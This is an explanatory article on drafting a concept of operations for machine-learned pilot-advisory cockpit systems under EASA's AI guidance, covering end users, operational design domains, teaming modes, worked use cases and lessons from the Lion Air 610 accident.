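# Concept of operations for a pilot-advisory AI system: end users, teaming mode and level of automation

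## What is a concept of operations, and what is a pilot-advisory AI system?

A concept of operations (ConOps) describes, from the user's point of view, who will use a system, what they will use it for and under which conditions. Engineers write one before the design is settled. A pilot-advisory AI system is a cockpit system that gives a flight crew information, options or a recommended manoeuvre and leaves the decision to them. Its "AI" part is machine-learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

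In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would approve such a system. EASA certifies aircraft types and drafts the EU's safety rules for civil aviation. Its AI Concept Paper (Issue 2, March 2024) is guidance, not law. EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives for developers to work with until formal rules exist. Those rules are in preparation, and in November 2025 EASA released draft detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for comment. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a Proposed Issue 03 of the paper, which adds more autonomous systems and further AI techniques.

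### The ConOps and its neighbours

One of the Concept Paper's objectives is for the developer to define and document a ConOps. The term has two senses, and a search for a template will turn up both. The international standard on requirements is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which engineers usually cite as 29148. It defines a "concept of operations" as an organisation's broad statement of what it assumes or intends about an operation or series of operations. Such statements often appear in long-range strategic plans. The standard uses a separate term, "operational concept", for a description of one specific system as its users and operators see it.

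EASA's ConOps is an operational concept in this vocabulary, because it describes a particular product or AI-based system with which a human has tasks to achieve. The name probably survives from older usage. IEEE (1998), a guide that 29148 later replaced, used "ConOps" for a document describing a proposed system from the users' viewpoint. A developer who consults 29148 for help should therefore turn to the annex on the "system operational concept", which is normative (binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard in full), and not to the annex titled "Concept of operations", which is only informative.

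A requirements specification is a separate document from a concept of operations. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions, and a system requirements specification as a structured collection of these, covering functions, performance, design constraints and other attributes. For a system that suggests diversion airports, one requirement might read, "The system shall display at least three airports within five seconds of a request." A tester can check this, but it leaves out who makes the request, what else that person is doing at the time, and what the crew should do when all three airports lie under the same thunderstorm.

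Fairley and Thayer, in *The concept of operations*, saw this as a standing weakness of software projects. They wrote that users and buyers often find the developer's requirements hard to understand, and that the specification typically contains little or nothing about the system's operational characteristics. They were referring to a 1984 standard. The current definition includes the system's operational environments, so the gap is narrower on paper. But a list of requirements still doesn't show how events unfold when the system is used. A ConOps does this through operational scenarios, which are imagined sequences of events in which users, system and surroundings interact. Engineers use the scenarios to evaluate the requirements and later to check the finished system. A product can meet every one of its requirements and still be no use to the people in the cockpit, and a scenario is an easy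 way to find that out.

The flight manual comes at the end of development. It is the approved document that a crew flies by, and it gives the limitations, normal and emergency procedures, and performance figures of the aircraft as built. When engineers draft a ConOps, there may be nothing built yet. They include information that no pilot needs in flight, such as their assumptions about the crew's training and the risks they have already identified. A limitation that the developer sets in the ConOps, such as no use below a certain height, can appear in the manual years later.

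### What an advisory system leaves to the pilot

An advisory system leaves decisions and actions to the pilot. In EASA's scheme of AI levels, which a later section explains, the lowest level is for systems that assist. EASA specifies that at this level the end user makes the decision with the system's support and carries out every action. A system that can select an action and carry it out belongs at a higher level, even if the pilot can override it at any time. A display that recommends a descent is therefore advisory, but a system that sends the same recommendation to the autopilot to carry out is not.

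Advisory systems differ a good deal in how much they leave to the pilots. A traffic alert leaves a lot to them, because it shows only that another aircraft is near and roughly where. The pilots look for it, judge whether it matters and think of a response themselves.

A system that ranks diversion airports takes over more of the crew's analysis. For *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, Würfel, Djartov and colleagues interviewed pilots and studied videos of simulated emergencies to find out where an AI-based assistant would be welcome. Crews wanted help under high workload, especially with decisions. The case that stood out was the sudden need for another airport after a technical failure or an unforeseen change at the destination. The pilots then have to collect information, interpret it and discuss their options while flying the aircraft. The proposed system would support each of these steps.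 The crew would still choose the airport, and would also have to notice if the system's ranking left out a good one.

A recommended avoidance manoeuvre leaves the pilot very little to decide. A collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", when it calculates that another aircraft may come too close. The pilot has only seconds to respond, and European operating rules require the crew to follow the advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

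None of these examples needs machine learning. Conventional software has provided traffic alerts and resolution advisories in airliners for decades, and EASA counts a system as AI-based only if it includes at least one machine-learning model. One reason to add a model is to save memory. ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system, looks up its advisories in precalculated data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint on how to apply EASA's guidance, explains that these data are hard to fit on certified cockpit hardware. Researchers have therefore proposed neural networks that reproduce the data in less memory. The compression loses some information, so a network could occasionally give a different advisory from the original table, and some designs add a safeguard to correct this.

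### Which pilot?

"The pilot decides" is a vague phrase in a cockpit with two pilots. Three roles matter here, and two of them change hands.

The pilot in command is the person the operator has designated to command the flight, normally the captain on an airline flight. He or she is responsible for the flight's safe conduct and has the final say. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches that path and the instruments, usually handles the radio and checklists, and speaks up when something departs from the plan. The captain and first officer commonly swap flying and monitoring from one flight to the next, but the captain remains in command even when the first officer is flying.

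Each pilot uses advice differently, depending on their role. A diversion leaves time to talk, so the pilot monitoring might call up the list of airports and read it out while the pilot flying controls the aircraft and the pilot in command, who may be either of them, chooses the airport. With a resolution advisory, the crew cannot divide the work this way, because the pilot flying must respond on the controls immediately, whoever is in command. A ConOps that refers only to "the crew" leaves open who reads the advice, who judges it and who acts on it, and a designer needs to know this to place a display or word an alert.

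### Why a machine-learned part makes the ConOps weightier

For conventional avionics software, engineers turn needs into requirements and requirements into code, and a reviewer can trace a given behaviour back through the same steps. A reviewer cannot do this with a trained model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The choice of data therefore determines much of what the system will do, and that choice begins with the conditions described in the ConOps.

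The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the designers intend the whole system to work, in line with the ConOps. Aviation has always recorded such conditions, and the certification specifications for large aeroplanes already require it, but EASA considers the existing practice too informal for AI and introduced the term to make it more rigorous. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the machine-learned part, in more detail. It lists the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each one's values, and any dependencies between parameters. Developers use the ODD to select, collect and prepare training data, and later to monitor the data that reach the model in flight.

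Take a diversion adviser in which a trained model predicts how much fuel will be left on landing at each candidate airport. (The system and its numbers are invented.) Its OD might be a twin-engined airliner in cruise or descent over Europe, by day or night, with weather reports arriving by datalink. The ODD of the model would have to be far more exact:

- aircraft mass between 45 and 75 tonnes
- altitude between 10,000 and 39,000 feet
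- headwind or tailwind of up to 150 knots
- air temperature within a band that shifts with altitude
- weather reports no more than an hour old

For each of these, the developer would add how often the different values occur. A data team can use that list to work out which flights it needs and in what proportions.

Suppose the people who wrote the ConOps considered only closed runways and bad weather, and every scenario has both engines running. An engine failure forces a twin-engined aircraft down to a lower altitude and changes how far it can fly on its fuel. The training and test data were both based on the ConOps, so neither includes such flights, and the model passes its tests. Then an engine fails on a real flight. The aircraft weighs 60 tonnes and is at 22,000 feet with a 40-knot headwind. Each value is within its range, so an automatic check of the inputs against the ODD finds nothing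 wrong.

EASA calls data of this kind a "novelty": they lie inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside it if it had included a missing parameter, here the number of working engines. An "outlier" falls outside the range of at least one listed parameter, so a simple range check will catch it. A forgotten condition is therefore more dangerous than a badly chosen limit. The number of working engines could plausibly be forgotten, even though technical failures were among the situations in which the pilots whom Würfel and colleagues interviewed wanted help.

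A case omitted from the ConOps can still be added later. Developers refine the OD into the ODD as they work with the data, a safety assessment may expose the missing case, and EASA allows a novelty to be brought into the ODD after analysis. But Issue 2 covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, so the model does not learn the missing case in service. Adding it then means collecting new data, retraining the model and repeating the tests, which takes much more work than describing the case in the ConOps at the start.

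Makers of self-driving cars use "ODD" for the operating conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the OD. The difference is easy to miss because EASA adapted its definition of the ODD from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on levels of driving automation, but applied it only to the machine-learned part. A developer who follows the car makers' usage in an EASA file will probably write a description too coarse to specify a data set.

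Their methods are more useful to aviation than their vocabulary. EASA sets objectives for the OD and the ODD without prescribing how to write either. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* partly fills that gap with a procedure borrowed largely from the car industry. The developer first draws up a taxonomy of everything in the surroundings that could affect the system, under three headings (scenery, environment and dynamic elements), and then writes statements that include or exclude particular conditions. When applied to pyCASX, a collision avoidance system with neural-network compression, the method produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. More detail does not guarantee completeness, because by the preprint's criterion an OD is complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing. The preprint also expresses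 doubt that a single taxonomy could serve all of aviation. A good taxonomy reminds developers of conditions that somebody has already thought of, but it cannot show that there are no others.

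## Who are the end users, and what must be recorded about each?

Under EASA's first objective, CO-01, the developer lists the end users who are meant to interact with the system, before describing the operating conditions. For each end user, the developer records a role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training, qualifications and skills. Under responsibilities, the developer also states the teaming mode (none, cooperation or collaboration). "None" fits a system that only advises, because in the other two modes the system also carries out actions.

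Objective CO-02 adds each end user's goals and the high-level tasks they will perform with the system. Objective CO-05 calls for a record of how end users' views informed the development. The wording may still change. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its draft rules.

EASA defines an end user as the person who ultimately uses the system or is meant to, as opposed to people who support or maintain it. Pilots and air traffic controllers are typical examples. A technician who loads new airport data into a diversion adviser every month is not an end user, even if the technician works with the system more often than some captains do.

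Kairós Aeroespacial makes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options. AVweb quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." A CO-01 entry would have to name the captain or the first officer as the end user and state what the developer expects that person to know about the software.

### Who else needs an explanation?

Engineers, certification staff, maintenance staff and accident investigators also need to know how the system reaches its results. EASA asks for the same details of their role, responsibilities and expertise under a separate objective, EXP-01. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and at an appropriate time. These people are listed separately from end users because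 the two groups need different explanations. For example, a pilot may have only seconds to study an output, while a data scientist may have weeks.

One of EASA's worked examples is a visual landing system by the company Daedalean, in which a neural network finds the runway in a camera image and the system guides the pilot towards it. The engineers examined the network with saliency analysis, which shows which parts of an image most influenced the output and can reveal that a network has learned to rely on some object beside the runway. The pilot's display instead shows a magnified picture of the runway, with marks where the system has located its corners. If the marks sit precisely on the corners, the guidance will be accurate. A pilot can check this on final approach, but could do very little with a saliency map.

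EASA expects the recorded data to let investigators reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs, and identify when communication between crew and system got worse. That may require voice recordings, or images of what the crew did at their controls. An airborne system has to store the data in memory that can survive a crash.

Certification staff have needs closer to the engineers'. They want evidence of how the model behaves across its whole operating range, including where it performs poorly. A pilot choosing an airport has narrower needs, mainly to know why the system ranked one airport first and whether to trust that ranking today. Part of this is knowing where the data came from. EASA points out that in a two-pilot cockpit the pilots may be reading weather from different sources, and each needs to know which one the other is using.

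### How large is a high-level task?

EASA describes work in terms of goals, high-level tasks and tasks. A goal is the purpose of the joint effort. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that contributes to the goal, described at the highest level at which human and system interact. A task is a single, complete activity. In EASA's example, the goal is to manage the flight profile, the high-level task is to descend the aircraft, and the tasks include operating the airbrakes and throttle.

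For a diversion adviser, the goal might be to land safely at a suitable airport, and the high-level task might be to choose a diversion airport. Its subtasks would include collecting weather reports, estimating fuel and ranking runways by crosswind. Many crews already treat the choice as one activity with a set routine. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, describes FORDEC, a decision model from the 1990s whose letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. Ranking runways by crosswind is a small part of weighing risks and benefits. The crew may never see this ranking as a separate step, because they receive a list of airports.

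"Rank runways by crosswind" is therefore too fine a task for CO-02, and defining tasks this finely can also lead to the wrong AI level. If the high-level task is to choose an airport, the system supports a decision that the captain makes. But the software ranks the runways without asking anyone, and no pilot supervises the calculation, so a reviewer who looks at the ranking alone could conclude that the system decides and acts unsupervised. The reviewer could then place a simple adviser among the most autonomous systems, for which Issue 2 has no objectives. EASA warns against dividing tasks this finely because it can raise the AI level based on functions that the end user was never supposed to oversee.

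A task can also be too broad. "Complete the flight" covers everything the crew does, so a designer can't use it to decide what to put on the screen. To check a task, the developer can try to identify the moment when the user receives something from the system and say what the user will then do with it.

EASA's worked examples are poor models for this part of the file. The entry for an experimental Boeing system that taxis an airliner by itself lists the crew's tasks as activating, monitoring and overriding the system. These describe how to operate the system rather than a goal of the crew, such as "taxi to the departure runway". This entry and the one for Proxima, an imaginary virtual co-pilot, also use a shorter wording of the objectives that leaves out teaming modes and goals. EASA says it did not intend the examples to be complete, so a developer should work from the objectives themselves.

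### A user list for a diversion adviser

The table below illustrates an invented diversion adviser for a two-pilot airliner. The crew and the airline's dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, can both see its list of airports.

| End user | Role and responsibilities | Goal | High-level task | Assumed training | Teaming mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Commands the flight; flies or monitors; has the final say on where to land | Land safely at a suitable airport | Choose a diversion airport | Qualified on the aircraft type; half-day course on the adviser and its limits; one simulated diversion with it each year | None |
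| First officer | Flies or monitors; questions the captain's choice if necessary; takes over if the captain falls ill | Land safely at a suitable airport | Compare the candidate airports and recommend one to the captain | Same as the captain | None |
| Dispatcher | Follows the flight from the ground; informs the crew; does not choose the airport | Have fuel, staff and onward travel ready at the new airport | Check what support each candidate airport can offer and tell the crew | Company dispatch course; two-hour course on the adviser, with practice in reading its list | None |

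Both pilots have the same training because they take turns flying and monitoring, and because the first officer may have to make the choice alone. The entries are also specific enough to check. An airline can work out how much simulator time to book from "one simulated diversion each year", but not from "familiar with the system". If the airline won't pay for that time, the developer has to change the training assumption and recheck whatever relied on it.

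Practice with the adviser matters because diversions are rare. Ternus argues that pilots who use an adviser only in emergencies may lack the experience to judge its recommendations, and proposes using it on normal flights as well. This would help pilots become familiar with the system, but it wouldn't show them how the system behaves after an engine failure, so the yearly simulator session would have to cover that.

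#### Is the dispatcher an end user?

Whether the dispatcher is an end user depends on how the airline connects the ground to the adviser. A dispatcher who only exchanges messages with the crew and never sees the list is a source of information for the pilots, like a weather office, and should not have a row. In the version above, the dispatcher reads the system's output and uses it to do a job, which is enough to meet EASA's definition. The case for including dispatchers would be stronger if they could mark an airport as unsuitable, because their entries would then change the list the captain sees.

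EASA's examples differ in how they classify air traffic controllers. Boeing's taxi system receives its clearance from the ground controller by radio and reads it back, but Boeing treats these exchanges as "secondary interactions" for now. Proxima would also talk to controllers, and in its description they are a second layer of end users. The controllers' work stays the same, but they need to know that they are dealing with an AI-based system.

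A developer who is unsure whether to include the dispatcher as an end user should do so. This adds one more row and some training. Suppose the developer leaves the row out, and the dispatcher's screen updates five minutes later than the one in the cockpit. The dispatcher could then urge the crew towards an airport that the AI system has already dropped from its list, and neither side would have been trained to compare the times on their lists. The developer also cannot assume that dispatchers have followed a standard syllabus, since European rules do not require airlines to employ licensed dispatchers.

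#### What if one pilot flies alone?

If the first officer's row were deleted, the remaining pilot's row would have to change too, because that pilot would have to fly, use the radio, read the list and choose, with no colleague to notice a missing airport. An explanation that suits a pilot with free hands may be useless to one who is flying manually. In Proxima's scenario, for example, the autopilot fails during the approach on a flight from Paris to Frankfurt, and the pilot flies by hand to the landing.

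The developer could keep the system advisory, simplify the display and give the dispatcher a larger part in checking the list. Or it could hand some of the first officer's work to the machine. In EASA's description, Proxima takes charge of navigation and communication, handles failures and adjusts its support to the pilot's workload. Such a system collaborates with the pilot, so the developer could no longer record its teaming mode as "none". EASA expects the pilot to need today's expertise plus training in the AI-based system and the new kind of operation. Neither arrangement establishes who chooses the airport if the only pilot falls ill, which a ConOps for single-pilot flight would have to specify.

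### How users take part in the development

CO-05 is meant to prevent a developer from filling in the whole table without speaking to a pilot. EASA expects representatives of the end users to take part in planning, design, validation, verification and certification, and expects the developer to document their involvement.

For the taxi system, Boeing's researchers consulted a human performance expert and a representative end user. They turned the feedback into requirements, which they log and track through the system's checks. This tracking is a good model because a reviewer can trace a comment to its effect on the design. But one crew member is a small sample, even for an experimental system. A senior captain and a newly qualified first officer may want different things from the same screen.

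Work on the German Aerospace Center's diversion adviser, the system behind the interviews by Würfel and colleagues, began more broadly. Ternus reports that the researchers spoke to seven active airline pilots, who wanted better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route and help working out how a technical fault would affect the rest of the flight. They also insisted on knowing which criteria the system used and how recent its data were. A later prototype gives each airport an overall rating and coloured icons for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Pilots can open another page to see the individual values behind these. To extend the system to normal flights, Ternus held a workshop with experts, refined the interface over several rounds and tried it with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator.

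To turn this history into evidence for CO-05, a developer would link each request to the feature that answers it and explain why the designers turned down any others. The record should also state whom the team did not ask. Seven pilots can't speak for dispatchers, so the third row of the table would need separate interviews.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Unlike a pilot-advisory AI system, MCAS was conventional software that acted by itself, but its designers had made assumptions about pilots of the kind that CO-01 asks developers to write down.

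Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the controls and, if it persisted, switch off the electric trim, the system MCAS used to move the tail surface. Pilots already had a procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself. But Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training, so crews who had never heard of it had to recognise its failure from the effects.

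In its final report on the accident (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that the assumptions about crew response were incorrect, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. It also found that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond properly. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the same assumptions in a 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore did not face its other effects, including a vibrating control column that warned of a stall and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew faced all of these while the nose kept dropping.

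Boeing's assumption had some basis. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew, with an additional pilot in the cockpit, met the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. If asked only whether trained pilots could cope, a reviewer might well have said yes. But CO-01 requires the expected expertise to be written out, and the entry would have read something like "Has not been told that the function exists; will identify its failure while several other warnings are active." A line pilot reviewing that entry would have had good reason to object.

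## Is the system assisting, cooperating or collaborating?

The teaming mode in each end user's entry describes how that person and the system share the work. In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA uses "human-AI teaming" as a collective name for two relations. In cooperation, the system helps the end user reach the user's own goal. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and solve problems together on the way. They differ on four points:

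| | Cooperation | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end user's own | Shared by user and system |
| Division of tasks | Predefined; the user directs the work and the system gives feedback on the decisions and actions it carries out | User and system can change it in real time, along with their strategy |
| Shared situation awareness | Not implied | Needed |
| Communication | Not essential | Essential |

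Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. EASA acknowledges in a note that software has only a "situation representation", not awareness, but keeps the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. In practice, sharing means finding the differences between the machine's data and what the pilot knows. If the system has received a message about a closed runway that the pilot hasn't read, it has to point this out before the two can agree on a plan. The pilot also needs a way to tell the system about a thunderstorm visible only through the window. Collaboration therefore depends on communication, while cooperation requires less of it.

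The goal is the hardest of the four points to check. A machine that drives an aircraft to the runway heads for the same place as the crew whether or not it shares their goal, so a reviewer can't tell from its behaviour. The division of tasks is a better test, because a reviewer can tell from the design whether a task can pass between pilot and machine during the flight in a way that nobody specified beforehand.

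### Allocation schemes and allocation patterns

The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that may go to either the user or the system. The allocation pattern is who has which task at a given moment.

EASA illustrates the difference with a system that manages an aircraft's altitude. Its scheme could include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending or retracting the flaps, setting the thrust, and setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot. The system might have no access to the aircraft's other functions. During cruise, it may only monitor and manage speed to maintain altitude. During the initial climb, it may control the flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed. These are two different patterns within the same scheme.

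In both teaming modes the scheme is fixed, but the pattern is predefined in cooperation and dynamic in collaboration. A cooperative system could presumably still have one pattern for the climb and another for cruise, as long as the developer defined both patterns and the condition for switching between them in advance. In collaboration, the user and the system decide how to divide the work as events unfold, so the developer cannot fully specify the division beforehand.

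As an example of collaboration, EASA describes a descent in which the system manages the aircraft's speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages its attitude and trim. This division of tasks would suit cooperation equally well if it stayed the same throughout the descent. To collaborate, the pilot and the system would have to be able to change it. They would also have to keep each other informed, because lowering the nose tends to raise the speed that the system is controlling.

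EASA adds that a task can belong to the user or to the system, but not to both at once. The rule sounds obvious until tasks start to change hands in flight. If the system takes over the radio and the pilot doesn't notice, both may answer the same call. If it returns the radio and the pilot misses that, nobody will answer. A ConOps for a collaborative system therefore needs rules for the handover:

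- which events can trigger a change
- who may propose it, and whether the other party must agree
- how each party learns that the change has happened
- how the pilot takes a task back

Objective CO-04, which calls for the ConOps, mentions the allocation pattern, while EASA's guidance on meeting it mentions the scheme. A developer should describe both. For a collaborative system, the written pattern can only be a starting point, and the rules for changing it matter more.

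### Two use cases: a taxi system and a virtual co-pilot

#### Boeing's taxi system

Boeing's taxi system monitors the radio for its aircraft's flight designator or tail number, reads back the clearance and plans a route on an airport map. The crew check the route on a display, change it if necessary and activate the system. It then operates the thrust, nosewheel steering and brakes. If its laser sensor detects an obstacle, it stops, follows the obstacle or goes around it.

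The crew decide which route the aircraft takes. The system decides how to deal with obstacles and does all the driving, while the pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors it. Some tasks always stay with the crew, such as checking that the airport maps are current and judging whether conditions are suitable for automatic taxiing. The division of tasks stays fixed during the taxi. The pilots can override or disconnect the system at any time, but this ends the arrangement rather than redistributing the work. EASA lists the system as cooperative on these grounds.

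The readback is harder to classify because the system sends it to ground control without waiting for a pilot's approval, although the crew can correct it afterwards. According to the use case EASA publishes, the crew have only partial authority on this point, which is a mark of collaboration. The controller learns from the readback what the aircraft is about to do. If the system has misheard an instruction to stop before a runway, the controller may be the first person with a chance to notice.

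A ConOps for a finished product would also have to specify whether the pilot must approve the route again when the clearance changes during the taxi. According to Boeing's list of responsibilities, the system asks the pilot to approve a route before following it. In the scenario, however, ground control amends the clearance, and the system adjusts its route and reads the change back with no mention of a second approval. If the system waits for one, the aircraft may have to stop on a busy taxiway, but otherwise the crew are approving only the first version of the route.

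#### Proxima

EASA invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flight, as an example because it knew of no convincing cooperative or collaborative system outside research. EASA intends the pilot and Proxima to work together about as well as a crew of two.

Proxima can navigate, handle the radio, manage failures and configure the aircraft for landing, including lowering the landing gear. In the Frankfurt scenario, the autopilot fails and the pilot decides to continue flying by hand. Proxima then monitors the aircraft and the pilot and, depending on what it detects, may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or speak to the controller.

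Proxima has to estimate how the pilot is coping so that it can adjust its help. EASA's list of possible inputs includes blink rate, pupil size, grip on the controls, sweat, and heart and brain activity. Proxima would also compare its own information with what the displays show the pilot, and respond to any mismatch that matters for the pilot's decision. This is a concrete version of "shared situation awareness" between a person and a machine, although the machine has no situation awareness of its own.

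The pilot and Proxima both make decisions and act. The pilot makes the main decision, to continue the approach. Proxima makes some others and carries them out under the oversight of the pilot, who can override them. Unlike the taxi system, Proxima can also change the division of tasks as the situation develops. EASA expects Proxima to use natural language and lists "argumentation / negotiation" among the abilities for speech.

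Suppose Proxima detects a high workload and offers to take over the radio, and the pilot, busy with a crosswind, says nothing. EASA does not specify whether Proxima may treat this silence as consent. Requiring an answer adds to the pilot's workload, but without one the pilot may lose track of who is talking to the controller. The rest of the entry is also unfinished, and its statement of expected benefits is copied word for word from EASA's entry for a system that suggests radio frequencies. Developers can use the Proxima example to understand what collaboration means, but it is a poor template for a ConOps.

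### Does an adviser cooperate with the pilot?

EASA classes the system that suggests radio frequencies as assistance, although it can look like cooperation. The system picks out a frequency from the controller's speech and proposes it to the pilot, who has to check it before tuning the radio. EASA reserves cooperation for the level above. On this strict reading, the entry for an advisory system under CO-01 is "none".

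EASA's definition of cooperation gives the ordinary reading some support. An adviser helps the user reach the user's own goal, works under a predefined division of tasks, and doesn't need to share situation awareness or hold a conversation. It fails to match the definition only because a cooperative system gives feedback on how it is carrying out decisions or actions, and an adviser doesn't carry out any.

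Other writers use the words more loosely. *Toward AI standardization* (2025), a framework for AI in transport, describes Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian roles in "human-AI collaboration". The Co-Pilot can adjust steering, braking or speed, but even the Advisor counts as collaborating. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a survey, includes a team in which a person makes an initial decision, considers the AI's recommendation and then decides. A developer who used the words this way could easily label a system "collaboration" when EASA would regard it as having no teaming mode.

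How the developer classifies the system affects the rest of the ConOps. If the developer enters "cooperation", a reviewer will expect to read what the system does by itself, how it reports back and how the pilot can stop it. The developer of a system that only displays a list of airports has nothing to write on these points. The reviewer may then suspect that the developer has left out a function, or may give the system a higher AI level than it deserves.

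If the developer enters "none", the ConOps still has to cover the division of tasks, because CO-04 applies to advisory systems too. A diversion adviser collects data, compares airports and recommends some of them, while the pilot chooses an airport and flies there. This division stays the same throughout the flight. The developer also has to describe how the crew will use the advice. EASA warns of complacency and over-reliance even with the radio-frequency system, so a system marked "none" can still influence the pilot.

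The strict reading is safer for the CO-01 entry because reviewers will apply EASA's definitions to it. Elsewhere in the ConOps, the developer can describe the relationship without either disputed word: "The system recommends airports to the captain, who chooses one and carries out the diversion."

#### When an adviser starts to do more

Small additions can move an adviser out of the "none" category. For example, the simplest version of a hypothetical diversion adviser shows the captain a list of airports, and its teaming mode is "none". A more capable version waits for the captain to choose an airport, then enters the new route, sets the altitude and prepares the aircraft for the approach. This looks like cooperation, which EASA defines to include systems that carry out a course of actions after the user has made the decision. The most capable version can also take over the radio when it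 estimates that the captain is overloaded, and give it back later. If the system and the captain can reallocate tasks this way and maintain a shared understanding of the situation, they are collaborating.

The line between advice and cooperation is less clear than the example suggests. In one version of the radio-frequency system, the software automatically sends the frequency to the aircraft's electronics once the pilot accepts it. EASA still treats this as assistance, although it says that the two versions will need different levels of assessment. Entering one accepted number may be too small a step to count as a course of actions, but EASA doesn't say how many steps would be enough. If an advisory system has an "accept" button, its developer should therefore describe exactly what happens after the pilot presses it and use that to justify the chosen teaming mode.

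### Should anyone call the system a teammate?

Some researchers object to extending the word "team" to software. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who warned in 2022 of the risks of designing AI as a "teammate", including loss of human control. In a cockpit, the danger would be that a pilot trusts the software as much as a colleague. A first officer who says "the runway is clear" has trained for years, can explain what he or she saw, and will be in the same accident if the statement is wrong. Software can produce the same sentence even if none of these things is true of it.

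EASA partly accepts this objection in its note on situation representation. If the machine has no awareness, the pilot cannot share awareness with it as two pilots can with each other. EASA can ask only that the system's data match the pilot's understanding and that the pilot can correct the data.

Researchers who defend the idea of a team reply that a team can have a leader. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) treats the person and the AI as two "cognitive agents" in one system and uses theories of human teams to design how they interact, but keeps the person in the leading role. It applies this approach to an airliner flown by a single pilot with an AI co-pilot, where tasks move between the two as the flight changes. On this view, research on human teams is useful because such a cockpit would have some of the same problems, such as who speaks up and how one member learns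 what another is doing.

*Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) develops this idea further for single-pilot flight. The onboard system becomes a "cognitive collaborator" that takes part in decisions and shares an understanding of the situation with the pilot. The design principles require the system to behave predictably and the pilot to keep final control. A ground station joins the pilot and the onboard system as a third party, with equal access to information and a share of the responsibility. These two works build on the same framework, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

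*HCHAC* takes a middle position. It repeats Shneiderman's warning but also argues that as AI becomes more human-like, designers should give it social and collaborative traits so that human-AI teams can match or surpass all-human ones. It adds that even the most advanced systems should not have final authority over decisions.

All of these replies address the fear of losing control with a design rule that the human leads. A rule can give the pilot the final decision, but it cannot ensure that a busy pilot will exercise that authority, and a machine that behaves like a colleague may make the pilot less likely to do so. The argument about the metaphor does not provide the evidence either side needs. Objectors would need to show that the word or the design changes what pilots do, and defenders would need to show that pilots keep challenging a machine they regard as a partner.

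*Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* strengthens the objection by suggesting that an AI system could model how far to trust the human, based on the person's condition, behaviour and performance. An AI co-pilot might detect that an exhausted pilot was making mistakes and offer more help. But if the same estimate also determined which tasks the pilot could keep, the pilot's leadership would depend on the system's assessment. A ConOps would have to state whether the system can use this estimate only to offer help or also to take tasks away.

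The vocabulary of teaming is unlikely to disappear. The US National Academies titled their 2022 report *Human-AI Teaming*, and *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compares ways to familiarise people with AI teammates before they work together in high-stakes settings. Usage varies even within aviation. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results, describes the framework of the EU project SafeTeam as a way to support "cooperation between humans and automation". One phase of that framework deals with "human-autonomy teaming", and neither phrase reflects EASA's distinction. Outside aviation, *A Conceptual Framework for Human-AI Collaborative Genome Annotation* (2025) distinguishes teaming from human-centred AI, in which people keep the main decision-making authority and use the machine as a tool. Under that distinction, a pilot-advisory system would be a tool.

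In a ConOps, the label "assisting", "cooperating" or "collaborating" matters less than the description of what the system does. A reviewer can test "The system answers routine radio calls, and the pilot can take the radio back with one switch" in a simulator, but "The system acts as a member of the crew" is too vague to check.

### Does Proposed Issue 3 reserve "teaming" for collaboration?

Proposed Issue 03 probably limits "teaming" to collaboration, whereas Issue 2 uses the term for both cooperation and collaboration. The most direct evidence for this change is second-hand. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes the higher form of Level 2 as "collaboration, also called human-AI teaming" and the lower form only as cooperation.

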